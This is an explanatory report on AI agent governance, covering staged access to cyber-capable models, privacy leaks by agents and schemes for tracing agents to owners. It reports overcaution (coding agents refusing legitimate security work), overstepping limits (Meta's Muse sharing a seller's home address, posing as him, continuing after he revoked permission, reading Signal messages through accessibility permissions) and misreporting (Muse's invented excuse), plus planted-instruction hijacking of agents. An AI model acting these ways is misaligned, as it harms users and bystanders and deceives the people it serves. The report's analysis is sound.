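
Both companies later widened access. In June, 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, for a total of around 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. In August, Anthropic offered Mythos 5's abilities through security companies (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). From October, six months after Anthropic had started with about 50 chosen organisations, even independent researchers could apply to use Mythos 5.1.

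OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to Daybreak customers on 3 September, before its planned release to paying subscribers, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). By the end of November, OpenAI had reduced Astra's refusals for some Blue users whose organisations also had Red approval, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra still required Red. OpenAI loosened limits on the older model while keeping them on its successor, roughly as Toner's argument recommends.

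### Power over who qualifies

Staged access lets a company decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Governments also gain power, through the joint reviews and through orders to suspend access. Anthropic has published a statement on one such order, a US government directive covering one of its models. A foreign hospital that relies on such a model could lose it because of a decision in Washington.

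Amodei takes this objection more seriously in his essay than his company, Anthropic, does in its programme. He is probably more worried about governments and other powerful actors using AI to seize power than about lone attackers, and he wants any state intervention to be as narrow as possible. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing. Until such a body exists, the company that sells the model also decides who gets full access to it.

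### Refusals of legitimate work

The first safeguards also blocked harmless requests. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reports that Anthropic's coding agent refused to look for interesting patterns in the settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to code. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that the same product refused to answer a question about a worm that targeted the product itself. In a forum thread called *Cyber blocks*, developers of security software complained that most of their prompts failed and that they could find no way to apply for access through their coding tool.

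These are individual complaints and do not show how often such refusals happen. The October programme did add a route for users of outside tools, but Anthropic warns that approved users will still see some wrong refusals, and high demand has delayed Red Team reviews beyond the two-week target. Independent researchers cannot apply for the top tiers at either company, however skilled they are. A testing firm needs a business registration at least a year old unless it has recognised credentials, such as an accreditation. Identity checks are also imperfect, because a passport does not show what its holder intends to do. They do leave a record that investigators can use later, which is some deterrent to anyone who fears being caught.

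### When anyone can download the capability

Refusals and vetting don't apply to an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that models on local hardware make it impossible to detect misuse for weapons of mass destruction or to enforce safeguards. Supporters of the adaptation buffer accept this, expect restrictions to fail eventually, and judge them by how much defenders fix before then.

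This reply works better for software than for biology. A repaired software flaw generally stays repaired, and Amodei himself thinks defenders have a better chance in cybersecurity. Nobody can protect people in advance against every possible disease, so the buffer would have to last until governments were screening DNA orders, had improved the air in buildings and were ready to produce vaccines quickly. If open-weight models catch up within months, the buffer will be far too short. Longer limits on AI face Toner's objection, and leaving biology unrestricted means accepting the risk Amodei warns about. The controls on laboratory suppliers that Kapoor and Narayanan favour would help, but they would not stop someone who already works in a well-equipped laboratory.

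### Keeping the list short

Supporters of restriction answer many of these objections by proposing to limit only a few capabilities. Bostrom's argument justifies stronger policing only against acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, which clearly include releasing a plague but not testing a company's network with its permission. A short list of restrictions would barely affect most owners of a personal agent. It would also do little about more common harms, since a user needs only web search and email to send hostile letters to a former partner's employer.

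But the list can grow. Anthropic added classifiers for biological weapons in mid-2025 and for cybersecurity in April 2026, each time because it judged its models were becoming more dangerous. That judgement may have been right both times, but outsiders had no say in it. Amodei's preferred remedy is a law with clear thresholds. Such a law could stop a company from dropping a costly safeguard, and it would let courts and voters challenge a limit that went too far.

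## The case for privacy and for agents loyal to their users

A company can vet every customer, refuse every dangerous request and still sell an agent that serves the company better than the customer. An agent that reads its user's mail, messages, calendar and card statements may know more about that person than a spouse or doctor does, so privacy advocates conclude that it should answer only to that person. In *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, Reisman and Whitt (2024) ask of every such system "whom does it serve?" They distinguish an agent's ability to finish complex tasks without supervision from its "agentiality", meaning how far it is authorised to represent its user and does so faithfully. They think developers have worked on ability and neglected agentiality.

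The view is that an agent should send information only where its user would expect, and that it should be loyal to the user. An agent can fail to protect privacy without being disloyal. In Muse's best-known mistake, a stranger received the user's home address, though Meta had nothing obvious to gain.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

Contextual integrity is the view that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, contrasts her theory with the idea that privacy means secrecy. Tenants tell building owners about their finances and clients expect lawyers to reveal their qualifications, and nobody's privacy suffers. But a man whose friend tells others about his troubled marriage has reason to be angry. According to Nissenbaum, a privacy norm has five parameters:

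- the subject, meaning the person whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information may pass, such as confidentiality.

A change in any of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Nissenbaum's example is a video camera in a public place. The camera captures the same information that any passer-by could see, as its defenders argue. It changes the transmission principle, though, because people can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever is watching the recording.

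Her theory also conflicts with "notice and choice", the common practice of treating a use of data as acceptable once users have been told about it and agreed. A norm can require consent, but consent doesn't make every flow of information appropriate. This matters for agents because their makers usually defend them by saying that the user granted permission.

### The buyer at the door

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's AI agent, handle the sale as an experiment. Within a day, Muse had agreed to a sale and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb didn't know about the visit (Associated Press, *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

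Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, a Greek-language article that draws on the Guardian's reporting, adds that the buyer had brought his wife and daughter and waited about 20 minutes. An hour after he complained, he received an apology with an invented excuse, also written by Muse. He believed throughout that he was talking to Robb.

Robb had chosen "always allow" when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which included his pickup address. He assumed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address. When he asked Muse about it, Muse replied that it had wrongly combined two permissions, one to use the address as a pickup point and one to answer buyers automatically. That explanation fits the facts, but it is weak evidence because a language model can produce a plausible reason after the event. Robb then told Muse to stop giving out the address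 and asked friends to test it, but Muse gave the address to five more people.

Nissenbaum's parameters show where each exchange went wrong:

| Flow | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Information | Condition | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb enters a pickup address | Robb | Robb | Marketplace and Muse | Home address | Robb chooses to share it | Yes |
| Muse gives the buyer the address | Robb | Muse, writing as Robb | Buyer | Home address | The seller has accepted this buyer and expects him | No |
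| Muse confirms that Robb is there | Robb | Muse, writing as Robb | Buyer | Whereabouts | The seller says so himself, truthfully | No |
| The buyer announces his arrival | Buyer | Buyer | Muse, which he takes for Robb | Whereabouts and a photo of the entrance | The seller is the one reading | No |
| Muse answers the friends' test | Robb | Muse, writing as Robb | Five people | Home address | Robb still permits it | No |

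Sellers on Marketplace often give buyers their addresses, but they usually decide for each buyer, once they have agreed on a time. Keeping addresses secret would make pickups impossible, and a rule that let agents share them freely would excuse what Muse did. A user can't set the seller's usual condition with an "always allow" button, which approves a whole category of actions in advance.

Meta can reply that Robb pressed the button. According to Politis, the Meta executive David Singleton said that in similar reports the company had examined earlier, Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb insists that it did not in his case, and outsiders can't check the logs. But the five later disclosures are hard to defend even under notice and choice, because Robb had withdrawn his permission by then. Meta did admit a different error, in which Muse apparently suggested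 that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum price for another item.

Other people's information is exposed too. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family sent. Suppose a woman emails her brother about her illness. She chose to tell him, but if he has connected an agent to his inbox, a company's cloud computer now processes her diagnosis. She was never asked for permission and may not know that the agent exists. Disconnecting it later may not help her much. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto says there is "no taking back" data that an agent has already seen.

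### How often agents disclose too much

Researchers have started to measure how often such disclosures happen without an attacker. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on everyday requests in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Each of the 117 scenarios specified what the agent had to share and what it had to leave out. Twelve of the agents leaked forbidden items in more than half of the scenarios, and the average was 67.9%. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send Nora a status update with the remaining tasks. It sent her all twelve items on the to-do list, including ones about the vet, the plumber and the dry-cleaner.

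An agent's skill was a poor predictor of its discretion. Gemini 3.1 Pro did what the user asked in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked private information in 98.3%. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 81.2% and leaked in only 14.0% of those it attempted. GPT-5.4 had a low leakage rate partly because it refused 41.9% of the scenarios. Opus leaked more often when it had to operate the apps itself, in 6 of the 14 runs that produced a message or other output, but that sample is very small.

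*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks in October. In a single run, the share of tasks in which agents leaked information ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, so the agent software matters as well as the model. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details they were supposed to protect, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They were better at protecting data that looks sensitive in any setting than data, such as a hotel booking, that can be harmless in one setting and revealing in another.

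Guo and colleagues also ran every task five times. For Opus 5 in Claude Code, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose from 32.5% in a single run to 46.0% across all five. If every run had carried the same independent chance of a leak, the share would have reached about 86%, so the failures were concentrated in particular tasks. This helps developers somewhat, because they can study those tasks, but a user whose request resembles them should expect the leak to recur.

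Neither study estimates how often agents leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made a test agent leak, and Goel and Gurevych used a search program to find difficult scenarios. Goel and Gurevych say their rates should be used to compare agents. Used that way, the rates indicate that the choice of product makes a large difference to privacy.

The same study also found that a simple instruction reduced leakage. Before writing a message, an agent had to name the recipient and the norms that applied to that person, which is close to filling in Nissenbaum's parameters. Across three models, this cut leakage in attempted tasks from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the agents did more of what users asked. Two other sets of instructions worked about as well. A separate filter that removed private details from finished messages did much worse. It had no information about the task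 and deleted things the recipient needed, so the share of useful results fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

### Protections that do not rely on the agent's judgement

Instructions still leave the decision to the model. Engineers can also limit what an agent receives, where it runs or what it can send.

**Data minimisation** means giving the agent only what the task requires. An agent can't disclose an address it never received, so Robb would have been safer with a public meeting place in his profile instead of his address. But nobody knows in advance which emails a trip will require, and minimisation doesn't protect data the task does need. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that safety training, output filters and privacy instructions were not enough to stop models from leaking private facts they were working with. The experiments covered eight closed models and only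 two types of fact, numerical digits and yes-or-no attributes.

**Processing data on the user's device** keeps it from the provider, which then cannot train on it, sell it or hand it to a court. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) describes Buterin's own attempt. He runs an open-weight model, Qwen3.5 35B, on a laptop with a powerful graphics chip. It produces about 90 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, and he finds anything below 50 annoying. He also keeps a large amount of reference material on hand, downloaded in advance, so that search engines learn less about him.

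Such a model can transcribe, summarise and translate. But it failed to write a difficult piece of cryptographic code, which Claude then wrote on the first attempt, and it gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km instead of 2,768 km. Many people can't afford the laptop, and Buterin suggests they buy a machine with friends and share it. Local processing also doesn't restrict what the agent sends. With the same permissions as Muse, an agent on Robb's own laptop could have made the same mistake.

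**Confidential computing** is for tasks that are too hard for a laptop. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a piece of hardware designed to let nothing out except the program's output. It works in four steps:

1. The hardware issues a signed statement of which program it is running.
2. The user's device checks the signature and the program.
3. The device sends the request in encrypted form.
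4. The program decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer, without keeping a record.

If the device skips the check, the user must trust the provider. Buterin warns that people break this hardware "all the time", and expects it to reduce leaks greatly but not to rule them out. The hardware also doesn't hide who sent a request, so he would add methods that make requests anonymous and impossible to link to each other. Those methods would make it harder to trace an agent to a responsible person. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, would give stronger protection, but it is currently so slow that any model practical to run that way would also run on the user's own machine.

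**Double confirmation** requires both the person and the model to agree to a risky action. Buterin wants this because he hopes the two will fail in different ways, since a person may be absent-minded and a model may fall for a planted instruction. He wrote a small program that sits between his model and his accounts. It lets the model read his email and Signal messages and send messages to him, but holds a message to anyone else until he approves it. In one test his model refused to send a scam email for him, and on the second try it warned him to reconsider. For a cryptocurrency wallet, he thinks it reasonable to let up to $100 a day through without confirmation.

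This protection would have stopped Muse from sending the address, provided Robb had read the prompt, but it would not have kept the data from Meta. Buterin warns readers not to copy his tools and assume they are secure, and few of Muse's users are likely to install the specialist version of Linux he uses.

### Agents inside the operating system

A user who does all this still depends on whoever makes the phone. Signal, a messaging app, encrypts messages so that only the devices of the people in a conversation can read them. Once a message is on the screen, the operating system and an assistant built into it can read it too. On 20 November 2026, Signal announced that it would restrict screenshots on phones by default, according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026). Its president, Meredith Whittaker, called the new assistants an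 existential threat to Signal. She was most worried about Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini Intelligence because they are so deeply integrated into people's devices.

According to Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents*, the block uses a "Block Siri AI" setting on iPhones and an older screen-security option on Android phones. Users can turn off either one. The block does not stop agents from reading notifications or searching files, and it does nothing if the other person in the chat has disabled it. Signal says it can't offer reliable protection on Macs.

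Signal had done something similar in May 2025, when it blocked Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots every few seconds so that users can search their past activity. Microsoft had already delayed Recall, added a sign-in check and let users exclude apps, according to Windows Central's *Signal now blocks Windows Recall from taking snapshots of your chats*. Signal thought these changes were not enough. Help Net Security's *Signal blocks Microsoft Recall from screenshotting conversations* (2025) reports its complaint that Recall skipped private browser windows by default but not messaging apps. To block Recall, Signal had to use a technique designed to prevent the copying of films, which can interfere with the screen readers that blind people use.

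Signal wants a simple way for developers to exclude their apps from AI processing, including screen reading and access to notifications and files, according to ETV Bharat's *Signal Blocks Screenshots To Stop AI Agents Reading Private Chats* (2026). On 2 October, Apple announced new controls for the Mac because agents were reaching mail, messages and browsing history without users' full knowledge. Signal is talking to Apple and Google and is cautiously optimistic.

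Meta's agent, Muse, is part of the dispute because Reuters found that it could read Signal messages without Meta's official connection tool. On Android it read them from notifications, and on a Mac it used permissions meant for accessibility software. Apple closed the Mac route in the week of Signal's announcement. According to Head Topics' *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block AI Agent Privacy Threats*, Meta says that agents must see and operate a computer to be useful, and that Muse uses only the permissions people grant. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called access to Apple's Messages "entirely opt-in". But Inc. columnist Jason Aten said Muse had monitored his notifications, including those from Messages, though he had not granted the permissions Stone described.

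Meta has a reasonable point that adults may let an assistant read their own messages, and Signal lets them do so by turning off the block. The argument is much weaker for the other person in the conversation, who chose Signal so that no company would read the messages. Software that reads every chat automatically is different from a friend showing someone a chat, which was always possible.

Signal's remedy could hurt people who want loyal agents. If every developer could exclude agents, shops could do so to protect their sales. Amazon already blocks Muse's direct access to its store, and an agent that every app blocks cannot do much for its user. A right to exclude agents only from private messages would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which apps qualify.

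### Loyalty, confidentiality and the state

Reisman and Whitt take their legal model from fiduciaries, people such as trustees and lawyers who must act in a client's interest with good faith, care and loyalty. Robb's case looks like a failure of care. An agent would breach the duty of loyalty if it steered its user to a hotel that paid the agent's provider. Meta also owns Marketplace, where a buyer and a seller could both be using Muse, so Meta would run the agents on both sides of a bargain. The law generally does not let a human agent act for both sides without their informed consent.

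Reisman and Whitt doubt that pressure on large platforms will produce more than a "thin veneer" of loyalty. They want people to be able to choose their own agents and use them with any company, with technical standards that let one firm's agent deal with another's. They expect businesses to resist. Their December 2024 essay predates Muse and OpenClaw, and it sets out a direction rather than a draft law. Breaches of any such law would be hard to prove and could go unnoticed, because approval prompts don't show the options an agent rejected.

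An agent's duty of loyalty to its user also needs limits to protect other people, because a man who harasses his former partner would want a perfectly loyal agent too. Lawyers have similar limits, since they owe duties to the court as well as to their clients.

Making conversations with AI agents confidential would give them some of the protection that many legal systems give to conversations with lawyers or doctors. Without it, a court could order the provider to hand over records of what people ask about their illnesses, debts and arrests. But confidentiality could also shield a man who uses his agent to harass a woman, since his instructions to it may be her best evidence. Lawyers' confidentiality has an exception for clients who seek help with a crime, and a rule for agents could copy it. A harder problem is that lawyers can lose their licence for betraying a client. If a law made conversations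 with agents confidential without placing comparable duties on the provider, it might mainly help the company keep evidence of its agent's failures out of court.

Governments are the other concern. 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper summarising a Politico report, quotes Signal's Udbhav Tiwari as warning that states could demand the data agents collect. They would then not need to break encryption or install spyware. American law is mixed on how well such data is protected. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no constitutional protection for records held by their bank, but in 2018 it required police to obtain a warrant for extended phone-location records. An agent's memory may contain the user's payments, movements and private messages. A statute could require a warrant for all of it and limit each order to particular dates or subjects. Storing the memory on the user's device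 would also help, because the company would have no copy to hand over.

### Regulators and the law that already exists

Data protection authorities think they can act on AI agents without waiting for new laws. The Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide group of these authorities, adopted a resolution on AI agents at its November 2026 meeting in Brussels. According to the Italian website LSDI, the resolution focuses on applying existing data protection duties and on human oversight. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was its lead sponsor. The resolution does not itself change any country's law or set deadlines.

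Britain's Information Commissioner's Office co-sponsored it. On 24 November, as Muse was arriving in Britain, Malcolm (2026) wrote for the office in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that companies must build privacy into agents from the start. They must also be able to show that they comply with data protection law, including by reducing risks to the wider public. Malcolm promised action against firms that rush to market without considering privacy. The office works with Britain's other digital regulators in a joint forum, whose letter to ministers urges companies to approach regulators early and to demonstrate that they meet their legal obligations before launch.

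*AgentCIScope* gives this position some support. Guo and colleagues matched the information their agents had to protect with the text of seven existing privacy laws, most of them American, and found that those laws were specific enough to prohibit many of the leaks. Agents broke the European Union's general rules on processing personal data more often than its special rules for categories such as health data. A language model did the matching, though human reviewers who checked a sample largely agreed with its results.

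But the office's guidance on agents isn't due until spring 2027, months after Muse reached British users, and Malcolm concedes that agents raise new questions. Data permissions that keep changing may create security risks, and people may not understand what they are authorising. British data protection law also doesn't cover what individuals do for purely personal purposes. If a brother lets an agent read his sister's email, she would usually have to seek a remedy from the company that provides the agent, and she may not know which company that is.

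In the meantime, the office and Britain's competition regulator advise people to start with an agent's most limited mode and to check whether each permission covers one task or is ongoing. Even Robb, who reviews technology for a living, misunderstood what "always allow" would permit.

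## The case for making agents traceable to a responsible person

People who want agents to be traceable see the main danger as anonymity. Someone who gets abusive messages from an agent, or loses money to one, usually has no idea who is behind it, whereas the buyer who waited outside Matt Robb's home knew who lived there. An agent lets its owner act in many places at once, under any name and without being present. The owner therefore escapes much of what normally restrains people, such as the chance of being recognised. Supporters of tracing would let users keep that power, provided that somebody is responsible for how they use it.

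July's attack on Hugging Face shows that an agent can be hard to trace even when its owner is a well-known company. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, but the attack traffic gave no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source. The link emerged only when the two companies' investigations connected. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) calls for an "answerability chain", a path from an agent's act back to the person who authorised it, so that people can find out who set the agent's limits and who could have prevented the harm.

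### Shared systems outside the agent

Most safety research tries to make the agent itself behave better. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that society also needs shared systems outside the agent. They compare these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which affect everyone on the road, whereas a driving course improves only one driver. They assign this infrastructure three functions: attribution, interaction and response.

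Attribution connects an action to an agent and to a person or company. Chan and colleagues describe identity binding, in which a service checks who someone is and links that identity to the agent, much as a registry links a car to its driver. The name need not become public. An agent ID, a unique number for one running copy of an agent, can carry this link and certificates about, for example, which tools the agent can use. If the agent delegates parts of a job to other agents, the ID could also link their actions together.

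Interaction covers how agents deal with everyone else. A shop could give agents their own entrance to its website and close it if a harmful program spread among them, without shutting out human customers. Response means dealing with harm afterwards, through incident reports and rollbacks, which undo an agent's action as a bank voids a fraudulent payment. Because easy rollbacks could make users careless, Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with a deductible.

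Attribution is harder to get started than payment reversal. A bank that can reverse an agent's payment helps its customers even if no other bank does the same, but an agent ID is useless until shops and platforms recognise it. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other safeguards depend on.

### Which actions need a name behind them

Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, wants tracing for only some actions. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post that gives his personal views, Ball (2026) calls his aim "bounded legibility". He thinks that when an AI system takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders' physical wellbeing or property, it must be possible to tie the action to a responsible person or an organisation that people control. He adds that free expression requires anonymity and that "humans should be free to use AI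 anonymously in many settings". This is part of his wider argument for balancing power between individuals and institutions.

Ball's rule clearly covers an agent that empties a stranger's bank account but not one that answers its user's questions about an illness. A man who uses an agent to write to his former partner's employer every week is a harder case. He damages her reputation and perhaps her income, but not her body or, in the usual sense, her property. Ball could widen the rule to include him, but would then have to allow tracing people for what they write, and he wants to protect anonymous writing. So far Ball has stated the principle without listing the actions it covers, and most of the disagreement will be about which actions it should cover.

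### A fraudulent order from start to finish

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) worked out how an owner could prove that an agent has authority to act. They call delegation authenticated when the other party can verify that it is dealing with an agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it the permissions it needs. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which already let people connect apps to an account and sign in to one website with an account from another.

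In this invented example, a man in Leeds uses his agent to buy laptops with a stolen card number. The credentials follow South and colleagues, and one version hides the owner's name from the seller.

1. The man signs in to an identity provider that has already checked his passport. The provider issues a user token, a signed digital record that represents him.
2. He registers his agent, which receives its own token with a unique identifier.
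3. He signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It allows the agent to buy electronics for up to £3,000 until Friday, and it tells sellers where to check whether he or the provider has since cancelled it.
4. The agent orders three laptops for £2,700 and presents the credentials. The seller's software checks the signatures, the limit and the date. The seller sees that the agent acts for a verified adult, plus a reference number, but no name.
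5. The agent also presents a payment mandate. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's payment protocol for agents expresses the user's approval as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the order, so nobody can alter the order afterwards without breaking the match. The seller keeps the mandate, the credentials and a receipt. The identity provider records that the seller checked the token.
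6. The laptops go to a parcel locker. Ten days later the real cardholder disputes the payment, the bank reverses it, and the seller has lost both the money and the goods.
7. The seller takes the reference number to the police, or to a court. English courts can order a third party that has become mixed up in wrongdoing to name the wrongdoer, even if that party did nothing wrong itself. The identity provider then looks up the reference and discloses the man's name. It also cancels the token, so the next shop that checks will refuse his agent.

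The mandate proves that the man approved the order, but not that the card was his. Tracing did not prevent the fraud, but it is useful afterward. A thief or curious employee could not learn a customer's name from the seller's records alone. Chan and colleagues compare the identity provider with an internet company that gives police a customer's details during a criminal investigation, but they do not settle who should be able to request such details or under what conditions.

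The records could also protect an innocent owner. Suppose a planted instruction had hijacked the agent of a woman whose delegation token covered groceries up to £100. The seller would have seen that the laptops were outside her limits and should have refused the order. South and colleagues want such limits written in a fixed format that software enforces, because a model can misread a limit written in ordinary language. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a similar credential that lets a user's agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times.

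Tracing an agent to a responsible person doesn't work if the agent poses as a human customer. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent has the same permissions as the user who sent it. Payment firms are trying to give agents a reason to identify themselves. Visa has a protocol that authenticates agents to merchants, and OpenAI and Stripe have one for checkout.

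Authority is harder to trace when one agent delegates to another. OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from one app to one service. But a traveller's agent might pass a hotel booking to a second agent, which passes the payment to a third. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no standard ready for everyday use lets every service involved trace the authority back to the traveller. The extension proposed in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require services to check the whole chain and would prevent agents from passing on more permission than they had received.

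### China's two halves of a name

In the Leeds example, a single company can connect the agent with its owner, so a thief or dishonest employee has only one place to attack. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese system that divides this knowledge between two government bodies, a method they call split-knowledge binding. They helped to build the system, and three of the four work for state institutions involved in it.

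A person proves their identity, including through a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service then sends a confirmation to the State Information Center, a government body under the economic planning agency, with a reference number for that person that it uses only with the Center. The Center links this number to the agent's public key, the openly shared half of the key pair the agent uses to sign its actions.

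| Party | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's identity and the reference number | Which agent the person has |
| State Information Center | The reference number, the agent's key and its address | Who the person is |
| China's internet address registry | The agent's address | Anything that links it to a person |
| Shop or other online service | The agent's address, and that a verified person or organisation is behind it | The reference number and the identity |

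To trace an agent, a legal authority first orders the Center to hand over the reference number and then orders the ministry to match it to a name. Only that authority sees the information from both. A fraud victim cannot look up the agent's owner and has to persuade the authorities to act.

He and colleagues acknowledge the risk of collusion. If shops pool their records, they can follow an agent from shop to shop, because its address is the same everywhere, and its purchases may reveal who owns it. They still cannot get the name from the identity system. The Center alone can see which agents belong to the same person, but not who that person is. If the ministry and the Center combine their halves, or the state forces them to, the person is no longer anonymous. The software does not block improper orders, and nobody has to tell the person about the trace. Each body keeps only its own log,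 so an overseer would also need both halves to check a whole trace.

A threshold scheme would offer stronger protection. Several bodies each hold part of a key, and a trace is mathematically impossible unless enough of them take part. He and colleagues admit that such a scheme resists abuse better than theirs, but they kept the weaker design because the ministry's service already worked that way and would have had to be rebuilt. They also point out that the state would probably appoint the key holders.

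The system is voluntary. Regulations in force since July 2025 govern the ministry's identity service, but no Chinese law requires owners to register agents, and running an unregistered agent does not break the system's rules. If enough shops and platforms demand registration, though, owners will have little choice. He and colleagues wrote before the public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, so they describe a design with no record of use. They recommend such a system only where courts can restrain the body that does the tracing. They decline to say whether China's courts can, and outsiders cannot inspect the system to help answer that question.

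### Proof of a person without a name

In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which prove only that the holder is a real person. Each issuer gives a person one credential, and the holder appears under a different pseudonym on every website, so two sites cannot tell that they have the same visitor. This would stop one person from posing as thousands. South and colleagues would combine these credentials with delegation, so that a forum for humans could admit an agent that a verified person had sent.

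The closest to a national version since then is the Chinese ministry's identity service. In its anonymous mode, a website gets a confirmation and a reference that no other site receives for that person, but the service can give the person's real identity to authorised government agencies. European Union countries have until the end of 2026 to offer residents a digital wallet from which they can disclose selected facts, such as being over 18. World ID, a private scheme that Sam Altman helped to found, scans irises to check that each person enrols only once. It began before the 2024 paper, and regulators in Spain and Germany have ordered its operator to stop collecting iris data or to delete it.

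Proof of personhood suits voting or account sign-ups better than it suits agents, because one verified person can run hundreds of agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests that an agent's uniqueness would have to depend on its model, operator and declared abilities. Proof of personhood does not help with fraud either, since a defrauded seller would know that the customer was human but not who they were.

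### Who pays when an agent errs

Tracing an agent identifies a person, but a court must still decide whether that person is at fault. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes agents entering a legal system that is unprepared for them. "Vacuum" is a little strong, because older laws already cover many cases.

Users carry much of the risk of ordinary mistakes. Nearly every American state has adopted a model law from 1999 under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A user whose agent orders the wrong size will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy. Companies answer for the agents they run. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for itself.

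California removed a similar excuse by statute in January 2026. Defendants there who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not divide liability among developers, providers and users, and each can still argue that someone else caused the damage. Software suppliers may also be liable for what their customers do with their products. An American court let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers, and in May 2025 allowed older applicants to pursue it as a group.

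The European Commission dropped a planned directive on AI liability in 2025. A revised directive on defective products covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence. It compensates for injury, damage to property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss or breaches of privacy, so it wouldn't cover an overspent travel budget or the disclosure of Robb's address.

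These rules suit harms with an obvious defendant. Responsibility is less clear if a planted instruction causes an agent to pay a thief, because the thief has vanished and the user, the provider and the developer can each blame the others. Logs like those in the Leeds example would help a court here, because they show what the user authorised and what the seller checked. He et al. warn that a trace can still lead to the wrong person, since a fraudster can pay or threaten someone else to register an agent. In the Chinese system, that person needs to pass the identity check only once to register any number of agents.

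### Tracing as surveillance

A stable ID would link the things a personal agent does for its owner, such as buying medicine and contacting lawyers. Chan et al. warn that less anonymity could expose people to stalkers and discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use IDs to pick out valuable targets. He et al. accept that a tracing power meant for serious crime may spread to minor offences and civil disputes.

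Supporters reply that a system can keep owners anonymous to shops while letting courts identify them only in limited cases. Owners could also use separate credentials for different parts of their lives. South and colleagues suggest this for an agent's work and personal tasks, though mainly to stop data from crossing between the two. The reply is convincing about shops but weaker about the state. The safeguards that He and colleagues would add, an independent overseer and published counts of how often owners are traced, depend on a government that accepts oversight.

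### Agents that nobody registers

Criminals will not sign a delegation token, but a shop can refuse agents that lack one. Honest users could still run agents on their own computers, because in South and colleagues' scheme the owner registers the agent wherever it runs. People can't so easily refuse messages from strangers, so tokens would do less to stop a man from using an agent to harass his former partner.

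Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents that carry no credential. Most capable agents send their text to a model on a company's servers, and the company can tie each request to an account. An investigator plants a marker in something the agent will read, then asks the model companies to search their logs from a narrow period for that marker. If the agent's owner is careless, an invented reference code in a reply is enough to trace it. A criminal might rewrite incoming text to remove such codes, so the investigator can instead hide a pattern in the meaning or style of the messages, for example by writing as an angry customer who keeps changing the subject.

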